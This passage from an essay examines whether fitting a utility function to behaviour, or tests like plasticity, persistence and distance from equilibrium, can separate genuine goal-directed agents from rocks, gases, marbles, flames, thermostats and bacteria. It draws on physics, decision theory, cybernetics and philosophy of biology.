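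The isolated gas passes this stricter test, at least on the large scale, and so does the marble in the bowl, because friction steadily reduces its energy. This makes them better counterexamples than the rock. Physicists can measure what they maximise or minimise, whereas we had to make up a utility function for the rock.

### Goals and beliefs for any machine

A tailored function covers only what a system actually did, but an agent's goal ought also to explain what it would have done in other circumstances. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that a function can be tailored to that behaviour too. The paper's framework is a mathematical relative of Dennett's intentional stance, and it assumes an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs.

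At each time step, the system produces one of a finite set of outputs, which may depend partly on chance, and receives one of a finite set of inputs. The system's complete pattern of responses is its policy. The observer imagines an environment that takes in the system's outputs and sends back inputs. At some steps the environment also gives a success signal, which the system can't detect. McGregor and colleagues call such an environment a teleo-environment, and count a policy as optimal for it if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. When a system's policy is optimal for an imagined environment, the observer can consistently treat the system as believing it is in that environment and wanting the success. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

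Every system can be described as maximising utility in at least one way. If an environment never gives the success signal, every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal. This is another form of the constant utility function.

It is harder to find an environment for which the system's policy is the only optimal one, so that anyone who knew the goal could work out the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an environment exists if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that chance plays no part in its outputs.

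We can design an environment in which a thermostat's correct behaviour is the uniquely optimal policy. The environment sends "cold" and "warm" readings at random. As long as the thermostat has always heated after "cold" and never after "warm", it has a 50% chance of success at each step. After one mistake, it can never succeed. A thermostat that never makes a mistake is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while one that has three chances before its first mistake succeeds with probability 7/8. If we reverse the rule, the uniquely optimal policy is that of a faulty thermostat that heats only warm rooms.

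A machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to heat follows a mixture of deterministic policies, so its success probability is an average of theirs. If that average is the highest probability any policy can reach, every policy in the mixture must reach it too. Whatever goal we ascribe to the coin-tossing machine, some machine that never tosses a coin would achieve that goal equally well.

So the proof separates deterministic systems from random ones, but it doesn't separate agents from everything else. A rock's stillness is uniquely optimal in an environment where any movement would lower its utility. No environment makes it uniquely optimal for a person to choose randomly between curry and soup.

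The result changes if the system has limited abilities. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home but can't remember whether the first has gone by. A driver who always turns off, or never does, won't get home. A driver who turns off with probability q at each exit gets home with probability (1 − q)q, which is highest, at 1/4, when q is 1/2. Random behaviour can therefore be the only optimal behaviour for a driver without memory.

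We can even interpret a system as learning. After each input and output, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal for an updated environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, but it also assumes that success hasn't happened yet. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, only action A can bring another success, and if it fails, only action B can bring one. If the agent can't tell whether it succeeded, it should choose B, because its choice matters only if it failed. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its behaviour would conclude that it expected to have failed, although it had only a 10% chance of failing.

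The readings in this framework are far less constrained than von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, and one system can have many completely different readings. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength because it reflects the choices an observer has in taking the intentional stance. But they acknowledge that the framework doesn't yet rank any reading above another, and they doubt that it is often useful to explain an agent's behaviour by saying the agent believes it must act exactly as it does. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, they question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

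### The utility function of a gas

With the gas we don't have to invent an environment. Let u(x) be the utility of a state x, and let p(x) be the probability that the system is in that state. Suppose something maximises its average utility plus T times its entropy:

$$J = \sum_x p(x)\,u(x) + T S, \qquad S = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

T is a positive number that sets how much entropy, here the spread of the probabilities, is worth in units of utility.

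To find the best probabilities, move a tiny amount ε of probability from state y to state x. Average utility changes by ε(u(x) − u(y)), and entropy changes by ε(ln p(y) − ln p(x)). At the maximum, no such move brings any gain, so the two effects cancel:

$$u(x) - u(y) = T\,\big(\ln p(x) - \ln p(y)\big)$$

Dividing by T and taking exponentials gives the ratio of the two probabilities as exp((u(x) − u(y))/T). This holds for every pair of states, so

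$$p(x) = \frac{e^{u(x)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{u(x')/T}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If two states have utilities 1 and 0, and T = 1, the better state gets probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and the worse one about 0.27. Average utility is 0.73 and entropy is 0.58, so J is about 1.31. Putting all the probability on the better state gives J = 1, and splitting it evenly gives 1.19. Lowering T to 0.1 raises the better state's probability to 99.995%, while raising T to 10 reduces it to 52%.

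To apply this to physics, let the utility of each state be minus its energy and let T be the temperature, in units where Boltzmann's constant (the conversion factor between temperature and energy) is 1. J is then minus the thermodynamic free energy, so maximising J means minimising free energy. The formula becomes p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/T), the equilibrium distribution of a system held at temperature T. In a column of air, for example, a molecule's utility is minus its gravitational energy. If the whole column were at 15 °C, the air about 8.4 kilometres up would be 37% as dense as the air at the bottom.

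In the isolated gas that spreads through its container, every arrangement open to the molecules has the same total energy and therefore the same utility, so the formula makes all of them equally likely. The gas's utility function is constant, like the rock's, and the entropy term alone accounts for the spreading.

Because of that term, the gas also isn't an expected utility maximiser in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. An agent that satisfied their axioms would always choose the better of two states, but the two-state system is in the worse one 27% of the time. If both states had utility 0, the certainty of either would score 0, while a coin toss between them would score 0.69 at T = 1. Preferring the toss violates the independence axiom, which the coalition that multiplied its members' utilities also violated.

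The formula also works backwards. Given any set of positive probabilities, we can define another tailored utility function, u(x) = T ln p(x), for which the system is in "equilibrium". If it rains on 27% of days in some town, we can assign the weather there a utility of 1 for a dry day and 0 for a wet day, with T = 1. Utilities of 10 and 0, with T = 10, fit equally well.

The physicist's version is more informative, because we can measure energy and temperature each independently of the probabilities. If a molecule's two states differ in energy by 1 and we warm it from T = 1 to T = 2, the formula predicts that its share of time in the lower-energy state will fall from 73% to 62%. We can't make a comparable prediction from the utilities we gave to the weather. So we learn something new about a system from the formula only when u is determined independently of the probabilities it is supposed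 to explain.

### Choosing with limited effort

Researchers also use this formula to model people and animals that choose imperfectly. It is called logit choice in economics and the softmax rule in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a general version by accounting for the resources that thinking uses. Their example is an antelope that would be caught by a predator if it considered every possible escape route before choosing one.

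The decision-maker begins with probabilities p₀(x) for its options, which represent what it would do without thinking. It then moves to new probabilities p(x) that maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The first sum is the expected gain. The second measures how far the decision-maker has moved from its starting probabilities, and β measures its resources. The solution is p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)), so 1/β corresponds to temperature. Suppose the antelope has four equally likely routes, one worth 1 and the others worth 0. It takes the good route 25% of the time when β = 0, 48% when β = 1 and 98% when β = 5. As β grows without limit, the antelope becomes a perfect maximiser of expected utility. With a negative β, it would favour the bad routes.

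Ortega and Braun motivate the cost term with the example of a single molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into one half with a piston fixes one bit of information, and at room temperature this takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions also fixes one bit but takes more energy. They then show that if the cost of a change depends only on its probability, adds up over successive changes and is higher for less probable ones, the cost must be proportional to the logarithm of the probability. An earlier paper of theirs, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), brings in thermodynamics because every real decision-maker is a physical system.

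In this theory, utility is a drop in potential. The same formula describes how gas molecules redistribute when the forces on them change and how an animal's choice probabilities shift when it sees something to gain. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) uses the same definition of utility in a model that includes feedback from markets.

The same equation can describe a gas and an antelope without the gas making decisions, just as a circuit can obey the same equation as a pendulum without being one. For the gas, U stands for a change in energy, and 1/β is the temperature of the surroundings. For the antelope, U stands for how good a route is, and β reflects how much searching the animal can do.

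Still, decision-makers in Ortega and Braun's theory don't have to calculate what they maximise, so calculation can't be what distinguishes them from gases. Working out the best trade-off between gain and effort would be a harder problem than the one faced by a decision-maker with unlimited resources, so Ortega and Braun suppose that a decision-maker tries options at random until its resources run out. They compare this to drawing numbered balls from an urn and keeping the highest number so far. In one of their examples, the numbers run from 1 to 10, high numbers are rare and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the gain, so the best time to stop is after about 35 draws. An observer can describe this search as a trade-off between gain and effort even though the searcher never calculates one.

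### Utility as a code

Wentworth, who proposed the committee model of subagents, describes a related connection between utility and probability in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely things and long ones to unlikely things. In the best code for a given probability model, a state with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits. A code designed for a world that probably contains a finished house therefore gives a short description to a world with a house and a long one to a world with piles of timber. A builder who turns the timber into a house shortens the world's description under this code.

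We can turn any utility function over a finite number of states into a code in which states with higher utility take fewer bits. To do this, we give each state x a probability proportional to exp(u(x)), as in the equilibrium formula with T = 1. If there are only two states, with utilities 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and they take 0.45 and 1.90 bits. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits. We can also start from any probability model and derive a utility function from it.

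The average number of bits has two parts:

$$\text{average bits} = \text{entropy of the actual world} + \text{distance from the model}$$

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Ortega and Braun's cost term. It is zero only if the actual probabilities match the model's. An agent that can always bring about the better state averages 0.45 bits, although the world then doesn't match the model, which gives the worse state a 27% chance. But if something holds the entropy at 0.84 bits, the best achievable probabilities are the model's own, 0.73 and 0.27. Wentworth describes optimising with entropy fixed as making the world look like the model.

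This is a helpful way to interpret utilities, but it doesn't narrow down which things have them. Wentworth says explicitly that the definition doesn't require a separate part of the system to do the optimising. A physical system counts if the descriptions of its successive states get shorter in the chosen code, and we are free to choose the code.

### What a perfect fit proves

The researcher Rohin Shah used the trivial constructions to argue that behaviour can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. The *Comment* accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between goals and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

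Shah's conclusion seems right, and it means that a system isn't necessarily an agent just because a utility function fits its behaviour. It doesn't follow that minds lack utility functions, just as being able to draw a curve through any set of points gives us no reason to doubt that planets move in ellipses.

How the trivial constructions affect the claim about minds depends on how we read that claim. On the mentalistic reading, the function tailored to the rock has no bearing on whether a person's utilities are psychologically real. On the behavioural reading, the claim is false of anyone whose preferences form a cycle. A theorist can always avoid this result by redescribing the options, such as by treating "curry when the alternative was soup" as a different outcome from "curry when the alternative was a sandwich". Each redescription makes the claim easier to satisfy, and with enough of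 them it becomes as empty as the claim about the rock.

Even when the options are fixed, behaviour alone may not show whether a system works by maximising utility. *Goals and short descriptions* begins with an example of Shah's, in which two programs play the same winning strategy at noughts and crosses. One searches through possible moves and replies for the best result, and the other looks up each move in a table. Any utility function that fits one program's play also fits the other's. If we changed the rules so that three in a row lost the game, we could adapt the searching program by reversing its scores, but we would have to rewrite the table.

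### Does a utility function explain a thermostat?

In an online argument about thermostats, both sides agreed that a utility function could fit one but disagreed about whether it explained anything. A defender proposed giving positive utility to heating a room that is too cold and cooling one that is too hot. A critic replied that you could also model a thermostat in Lego bricks, but nobody needs Lego to understand one. The defender answered that Pythagoras's theorem is also a tautology, yet it is useful. In the defender's view, separating an agent's utility function from its beliefs shows which part of the agent stays fixed, which part the environment changes, and where the agent is trying to steer the future.

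The best reply is that knowing what people want is useful because it rules out most of the enormous number of things they could do. If you know that someone wants a warm room, you can expect them to light a fire, close a window, put on a jumper or phone a heating engineer, and not to do thousands of other things. A thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, and you can already tell from its design when it will do each, so giving it a utility function rules out nothing further.

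This explains why the thermostat is an awkward case. The utility function that the defender proposed for it is natural and gives the right predictions, unlike the one we tailored to the rock, but we don't need it. Whether we need one for people depends on how much knowing their goals adds to what we could predict from their habits and circumstances.

### Shorter than the behaviour

In the discussion below an essay by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences unless we begin with a narrow idea of which preferences are likely, though this seems to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, answered that we should ascribe preferences to a system when doing so would shorten a message describing its behaviour. This usually works because the preferences of the things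 we call optimisers last longer than the interval between our observations, and because similar things, such as different people, often have similar preferences.

Suppose you want to send a friend a record of whether a thermostat was on or off in each minute of a week, and the friend already has the temperatures. Listing "on" or "off" for every minute takes 10,080 bits. Both trivial utility functions fail the test because neither shortens this message. Writing down the tailored function means listing everything the thermostat did. The constant function takes almost no space, but it ranks "on" and "off" equally, so you still have to send the 10,080 bits.

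"Keep the room at 20 degrees" is a better utility function for a thermostat because it is far shorter than a list of the thermostat's actions. But the instruction "heat if below 20" takes only 16 characters, or 128 bits in an ordinary text file, and someone can use it without knowing how heating affects rooms. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) adds the requirement that no better description should do without goals altogether. For example, we can describe a coin that always lands heads without giving it a goal.

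The philosophical essay *Folk-Psychological Explanations* takes a similar view. Under its "unity condition", a system has genuine goals only if a single goal accounts for a range of its behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. The thermostat does not meet this condition, because one such generalisation covers everything it does.

We must compare a system's utility function with rival descriptions of the system, not just with a full record of its behaviour. If a short program reproduces what a system does, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to doing what the program outputs and 0 to anything else. This function is only slightly longer than the program. So every system with regular behaviour, including a planet, has a utility function much shorter than a full record of its behaviour.

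The comparison has a problem in the other direction as well. If a utility function predicts someone's choices, so does a program that searches for the option with the highest utility, and we could call that program a mechanical description. If we do, the description in terms of utility can never be much shorter than the mechanical one. The test works only if we say which descriptions count as free of goals, and that seems to require some idea of what a goal is. Even then, the shortest description may not reveal what an erratic chooser wants, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that it cannot.

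The answer may also vary with the observer. Yudkowsky accepts this and points out that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person as we predict a machine, without mentioning goals. For ordinary observers, he thinks it is useful to describe a system as optimising when they can't predict its next steps after a disturbance but can still predict a narrow final outcome. A taxi passenger may not know which turns the driver will take after meeting a closed road, but can still expect to reach the airport.

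The gas appears to meet most of this condition. If someone stirs it or heats one corner, nobody can predict the paths of its molecules, but a physicist can predict that its density will even out. The description "it moves towards maximum entropy" is also far shorter than a list of those paths. Any argument that Yudkowsky's condition excludes the gas therefore has to rely on the word "narrow".

In another online discussion, about Alex Flint's definition of optimisation as movement from many starting states to a few end states, a participant admitted that if utility is proportional to entropy, the second law makes every physical system an optimiser. But the participant added that such a utility function is extremely flat, because nearly all arrangements have nearly the same utility. In the toy gas of 100 molecules, for example, about 96% of arrangements have between 40 and 60 molecules on the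 left, so picking an arrangement at random would nearly always produce that outcome. The participant counted the degree of optimisation of the rock in the box as zero, because it has no fewer end states than starting states. Someone else in the discussion preferred to look at the computation a system performs instead of defining optimisation by outcomes.

How narrow an outcome is depends on what we count. If we count the possible numbers of molecules on the left, from 0 to 100, the range from 40 to 60 covers only 21 of the 101 possibilities. But there are good physical reasons to count arrangements instead, and almost all of them fall within that range, so the isolated gas does not reach a narrow outcome. Systems that lose energy to their surroundings do. At T = 0.1 the two-state system is nearly always in its better state, and a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at a single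 point.

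## Why is a marble settling in a bowl not pursuing a goal?

The marble reaches a narrow outcome, and pushing it only delays this, but hardly anyone would say it was trying to get there. Philosophers of science argued about such cases in the mid-twentieth century, though in terms of goals rather than utility functions. They wanted a definition of goal-directed behaviour that covered hunting animals, kidneys and homing torpedoes without mentioning minds, but their definitions kept covering marbles and pendulums too. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the task of finding a condition that excludes these the equilibrium problem.

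### Purpose without a mind

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts how this work led to a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. That paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), classifies behaviour by what an observer can see from outside. It calls behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and it calls active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a final condition. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, because its hands just keep going round.

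Rosenblueth and colleagues were most interested in negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. Someone lifting a glass of water to their mouth keeps correcting the path of their hand. In some patients with damage to the cerebellum, the hand swings further and further off course until the water spills, which they compared to a machine that overcorrects.

The marble causes trouble for this scheme. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, its motion roughly follows the equation

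$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -kx - c\frac{dx}{dt}$$

where x is its distance from the bottom, m reflects its mass, k depends on gravity and the shape of the bowl, and c measures friction. The further the marble is from the bottom, the harder gravity pushes it back. An engineer who wanted a motorised cart to stop at a mark on the floor could make the motor push with force −kx and the brakes with force −c times the speed. The cart would obey the same equation as the marble, and engineers would call it a case of negative feedback.

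We can't easily exclude the marble on the grounds that its energy came from whoever lifted it. Rosenblueth and colleagues allow an active object to store energy that came from outside, and a marble resting on the rim arguably does that. They also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, even though a soaring vulture may well be looking for food. Their remark that feedback needs "signals from the goal" seems closer to the real difference, because the cart measures its distance from the mark, while the marble just sits on a slope. We would still have to explain why the measurement is a signal and the slope isn't.

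### Plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) developed the idea further. Braithwaite tried to identify goal-directedness from patterns of behaviour, while Sommerhoff and Nagel added requirements about the mechanism behind those patterns. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, uses a hunting falcon to illustrate what these accounts have in common. The falcon's behaviour is plastic, because the falcon can reach its prey from many starting points and by different routes. It is also persistent, because the falcon changes course if the prey moves or something gets in the way. The definitions of plasticity and persistence don't mention desires or intentions.

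Nagel applied the same two tests to the water in a mammal's blood. When the blood has too much or too little water, the kidneys change how fast they remove it and the muscles change how fast they release it, so the level stays near 90%.

A marble passes both tests too. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the bowl, and if you flick it, it goes back. A pendulum does the same after a gust of wind. Nagel admitted that the tests applied to nearly every process that restores an equilibrium.

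The tests also have trouble with goals that are never reached. In an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse appears. The cat reaches no goal, and its crouching fits a plan to catch a bird as well as a plan to catch a mouse. Tugby discusses the obvious fix, which is to count what the cat would have done if a mouse had come out. This doesn't help with the equilibrium problem, because a marble stuck on chewing gum would also have reached the bottom without the gum.

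Nagel refused to accept that marbles have goals, because a concept that applies to nearly everything would not help us distinguish between things. Bedau adds that accepting it would also mean attributing the wrong goals to broken systems. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees jams and holds the room at 30, its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 30, but we want to describe it as failing to reach 20.

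People's interest in where a system ends up can't explain why an agent has a goal and a marble doesn't. Members of undiscovered species have goals even though nobody takes an interest in them, and caring about where a marble settles doesn't give it a goal.

### Variables that can vary separately

Nagel's own solution was to require that the variables controlling a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble doesn't meet this requirement, because its position fixes the force that pushes it back. In a steam engine with a Watt governor, weighted arms swing outwards as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. Engine speed and arm spread count as independent because, if somebody disconnects the governor, any speed is compatible with any spread.

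Nagel didn't make clear which variables must be independent, so Bedau tries six versions of the requirement and finds a problem with each.

| What a goal-directed system must have | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature has them |
| At least two independent restoring forces | A steel pendulum above a magnet has them |
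| Independent restoring forces that work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles lack them, since each responds only to the blood |
| Restoring forces independent of the disturbing forces | Systems that work properly lack them, since they match one to the other |
| The same, apart from any match the system itself brings about | Smashing the bowl destroys the match, so the marble qualifies |
| No simple and direct link between disturbance and response | We can complicate a pendulum as much as we like without giving it a goal |

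The fifth version, Nagel's considered view, seems to count everything we might test it on as goal-directed. Cutting a thermostat's wire stops the temperature from controlling the heating. A candle flame melts wax, which rises up the wick as fuel, and removing the wick breaks that link. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs interrupted by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often while conditions are improving. Some mutations leave it able to swim but unable to steer. In each case, the match between disturbance and response depends on how the parts fit together, as it does for a marble in a bowl.

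Against the sixth version, Bedau describes one pendulum hanging from another, with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that complexity isn't enough for having a goal. But nothing in the contraption measures how far the pendulum has swung. If we added a camera to watch the pendulum, and a computer that adjusted the magnet to bring it back to the centre, many people would be more willing to say the device had a goal. A thermostat and a bacterium also have a part that detects the error and a separate part that acts on it. With a marble, we can't remove whatever "detects" the slope and leave whatever moves the marble.

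### A goal must be good for something

Bedau concludes, more radically, that no description of how a system works can solve the problem. On this view, the marble's return to the bottom isn't goal-directed because it does nobody any good. The same motion would contribute to a goal if an animal's organ of balance worked like a marble in a bowl and helped it stay upright, or if a person put the marble and bowl on a table to check whether the table was steady.

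Something is good for a plant, in this sense, only if it promotes interests that the plant has regardless of what anyone else thinks of it. The plant needn't want anything. Water is good for it because water makes it better off. A whirlpool in a draining bath also needs water to continue, but continuing doesn't make it better off.

This gives the expected answer in all the test cases. A marble and a flame have no interests, a thermostat serves the people who use it, and a bacterium benefits from finding food. It also means that the energy a marble minimises doesn't measure how well things are going for the marble, whereas a utility function might measure that for a person.

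It is hard to say why a plant has interests and a whirlpool doesn't. Bedau acknowledges that this would take a theory of value, but maintains that it is hardly controversial to treat a plant's health as a matter of fact. Even so, we have replaced the question of what has goals with the question of what can be better or worse off, and people who disagree about the first may well disagree about the second.

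A system can also have a goal that benefits nobody, or benefit something without having a goal. A thermostat in an abandoned house goes on heating rooms that nobody uses. A pond that returns to its usual level after a storm may benefit its fish, but we wouldn't say the water had a goal. So the benefit has to play some particular role in the system, and we would need to know which.

### Far from equilibrium

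A marble needs no energy to stay at the bottom of a bowl, but a house needs constant heating to stay warm when it is cold outside. If it is 5 degrees outside and the house loses 150 watts for each degree of difference, holding it at 20 degrees takes 2,250 watts. If the heating fails, the house cools towards 5 degrees, its equilibrium without heating. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, distinguishes a stable system, which returns to equilibrium without effort, from a goal-directed one, which must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

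Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* defines a goal as an attractor that is far from equilibrium. In dynamical systems, an attractor is the set of states in which a system ends up, and its basin is the wider set of states from which it gets there. A system with such a goal shows plasticity and persistence because it returns to its course after any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. The marble also has an attractor and a basin, but its attractor is an equilibrium, so it has no goal under this definition.

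This definition excludes the marble and includes the thermostat (together with the room it heats) and the bacterium. But candle flames and whirlpools are also far from equilibrium, need a constant supply of energy or matter, and regain their shape after a small disturbance. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) makes the same point about hurricanes, since matter and energy constantly flow through them but nobody thinks they are trying to do anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that returning to an attractor is too weak a test, because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour.

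A defender of the definition could accept flames as very simple goal-directed systems, or add a further requirement. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) proposes that goals arise when a far-from-equilibrium system acquires reliable information about its surroundings, which depends on its history, and uses it to control its own survival. A bacterium does this when it compares present conditions with those of a few seconds ago. A flame keeps no such record. (Whether living things are also special because they lower entropy is a separate question.)

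### Patterns that turn away

The restriction may also exclude too much. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested it on Lenia, a cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that all change together according to the same rule. Each cell in Lenia has a value A between 0 and 1. At every step, the rule takes a weighted average U of the values around the cell and changes the cell's value accordingly:

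$$A_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(A_t + \Delta t\, G(U_t)\big)$$

The function G gives the amount of growth or decay, Δt sets the size of the step, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. With some rules and starting values, patterns that researchers call creatures appear and glide across the grid, keeping their shape.

The team hid parts of the grid from the rule, so the rule updated nearby cells using less information. If hidden cells carry a quarter of the weight in a cell's average and the visible cells contribute 0.12, the average becomes 0.12/0.75 = 0.16. Such changes distort a pattern and can destroy it.

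The researchers placed each of four patterns at the centre of ten environments with different hidden regions. They started each pattern facing each of 360 directions and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps, making 14,400 runs. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to. The Orbium did this best. It travelled straight until a hidden region came within range on one side, then turned the other way, more sharply as it got closer. Another pattern sometimes collapsed into a pulsating shape and came out moving in the opposite direction, and a third often slid along the edges. The fourth died when it met a hidden region.

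To find out why, the team placed a hidden three-by-three-cell patch at each point in each pattern's body. A patch on one side turned the pattern toward the other side. Patches caused the largest turns right next to the places where they were fatal, and large turns happened only during long recoveries that badly distorted the pattern.

Cool and colleagues attribute this to Lenia's rule, which treats all directions alike. A pattern that regains its shape has fully recovered, whichever way it faces, so a disturbance can leave it on a new course. The fourth pattern could also turn in principle, but a patch almost anywhere along its front killed it before it could.

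Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy, so Heylighen's restriction rules out its patterns, even though they meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness. Cool and colleagues think this is a poor reason to exclude them. They suggest it may be possible to place every system, including the ball in the bowl, on one scale according to the complexity of its attractors. On that view, the patterns' goal would perhaps be to keep their shape.

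This is a good argument against making energy part of the definition, but it is weaker evidence that the patterns have goals. A marble in a ring-shaped gutter behaves a little like them. After a knock, it settles at the bottom of the gutter again, but at a different point around the ring, usually further from the finger that knocked it. The Lenia patterns do begin to turn before their own bodies are hidden, but only because the rule takes in cells some distance away. A magnet also acts at a distance. The study covered only four patterns and one kind of disturbance, and it doesn't yet provide a way to predict from a rule whether its patterns will turn away.

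### Making the conditions of one's own existence

A different approach is to ask who or what made the bowl. In 2017, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued that an organism's activity has a goal because it helps maintain the conditions the organism needs to exist. A bacterium's membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes help make new membrane. These parts wear out, and the bacterium replaces them. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman calls this organisational closure, as Quanta Magazine explains.

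The marble did not make its bowl and does nothing to repair it. A whirlpool maintains its own shape but does not make the basin or the plughole. A flame is an intermediate case because it makes the heat that releases its fuel, but not the wax or the wick. A thermostat makes none of its own parts, so on this account any goal it has comes from the people who designed or use it.

Terrence Deacon and Miguel García-Valdecasas also think being far from equilibrium isn't enough. Left to itself, a self-organising process uses up whatever drives it, as a flame uses up its candle. In one of Deacon's examples, molecules that speed up one another's production also produce the pieces of a shell. The shell closes around them and stops the reaction before the raw materials run out. If the shell breaks, the reaction starts again and makes a new one. The reaction and the shell's formation each keep the other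 from destroying the conditions they both need.

López-Díaz and Gershenson use this idea to separate properties that other theories treat as one. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going, and goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable. It is an agent only if it can also anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. A cell could therefore be autonomous and have goals without being an agent. They emphasise time, because a cell's structures act, decay and need replacing at different rates. They also reject any theory that attributes agency to a system without specifying what evidence would count against it.

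This approach explains why a bacterium differs from a flame, but it ties goals closely to self-maintenance, and organisms often act against their own survival. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. We would still naturally say that the males' goal was to mate.

The approach also has unclear implications for parts of a mind. Hunger helps to keep an animal alive, as a kidney does, but that doesn't make either of them an agent. Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea to behaviour in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treating goals as temporary attractors within a self-maintaining organisation of sensing and moving. A habit that grows stronger whenever a person acts on it might be a simple example. There would be more reason to attribute a goal to such a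 habit, or to one of Levin's self-preserving memories, than to a marble, but perhaps no more than to a candle flame.

### Do observers supply the goals?

The proposed conditions give quite different results:

| Condition | Marble | Candle flame | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic and persistent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nagel's independence (fifth version) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
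| Good for something | No | No | Yes, for its users | Yes |
| Attractor far from equilibrium | No | Yes | Yes, with its room | Yes |
| Makes the conditions of its own existence | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Philosophers have judged these conditions by whether they exclude the marble and include the bacterium. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks whether we should trust those verdicts. Biologists rarely use "goal-directed" as a technical term. Philosophers apply it to very different processes, and understanding how a salmon finds its home stream does not help us understand how a tadpole becomes a frog. Psychologists have also found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps these processes have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone trying to do something.

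In *Intentions*, Minsky gives the example of a ball rolling down a slope. The ball seems to try to get around the obstacles in its path, but the impression of trying exists only in the observer's mind. Nagel thought it an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes always had an objective basis, according to Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. Before Newton, people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and they changed their minds as physics improved.

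Animals can mislead us in the same way. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and appear to survey the ground before setting off. Experiments show that they follow a simple rule about the horizontal lines in their field of vision.

Okasha doesn't conclude that all goals are projections. A system might contain an inner state that represents its goal, compare that state with how things are, and act to reduce the difference. That would be a real similarity between goal-directed systems, and one that a marble lacks. But the thermostat may meet this condition better than the bacterium does. A thermostat's setting arguably represents 20 degrees, whereas a bacterium that registers only whether conditions are improving doesn't obviously represent any goal state.

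In *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) are more hostile to talk of goals. They argue that if plasticity and persistence were enough for having a goal, every animal would have the goal of dying, since animals reliably end up dead from many different starting points. In their view, what we call an organism's goals are either adaptations, which natural selection explains, or mental representations, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have. They also argue that calling bacteria and ferns agents adds only a suggestion of psychology, and that explaining an organism's behaviour by its agency is circular if "agency" just means the capacity to behave that way.

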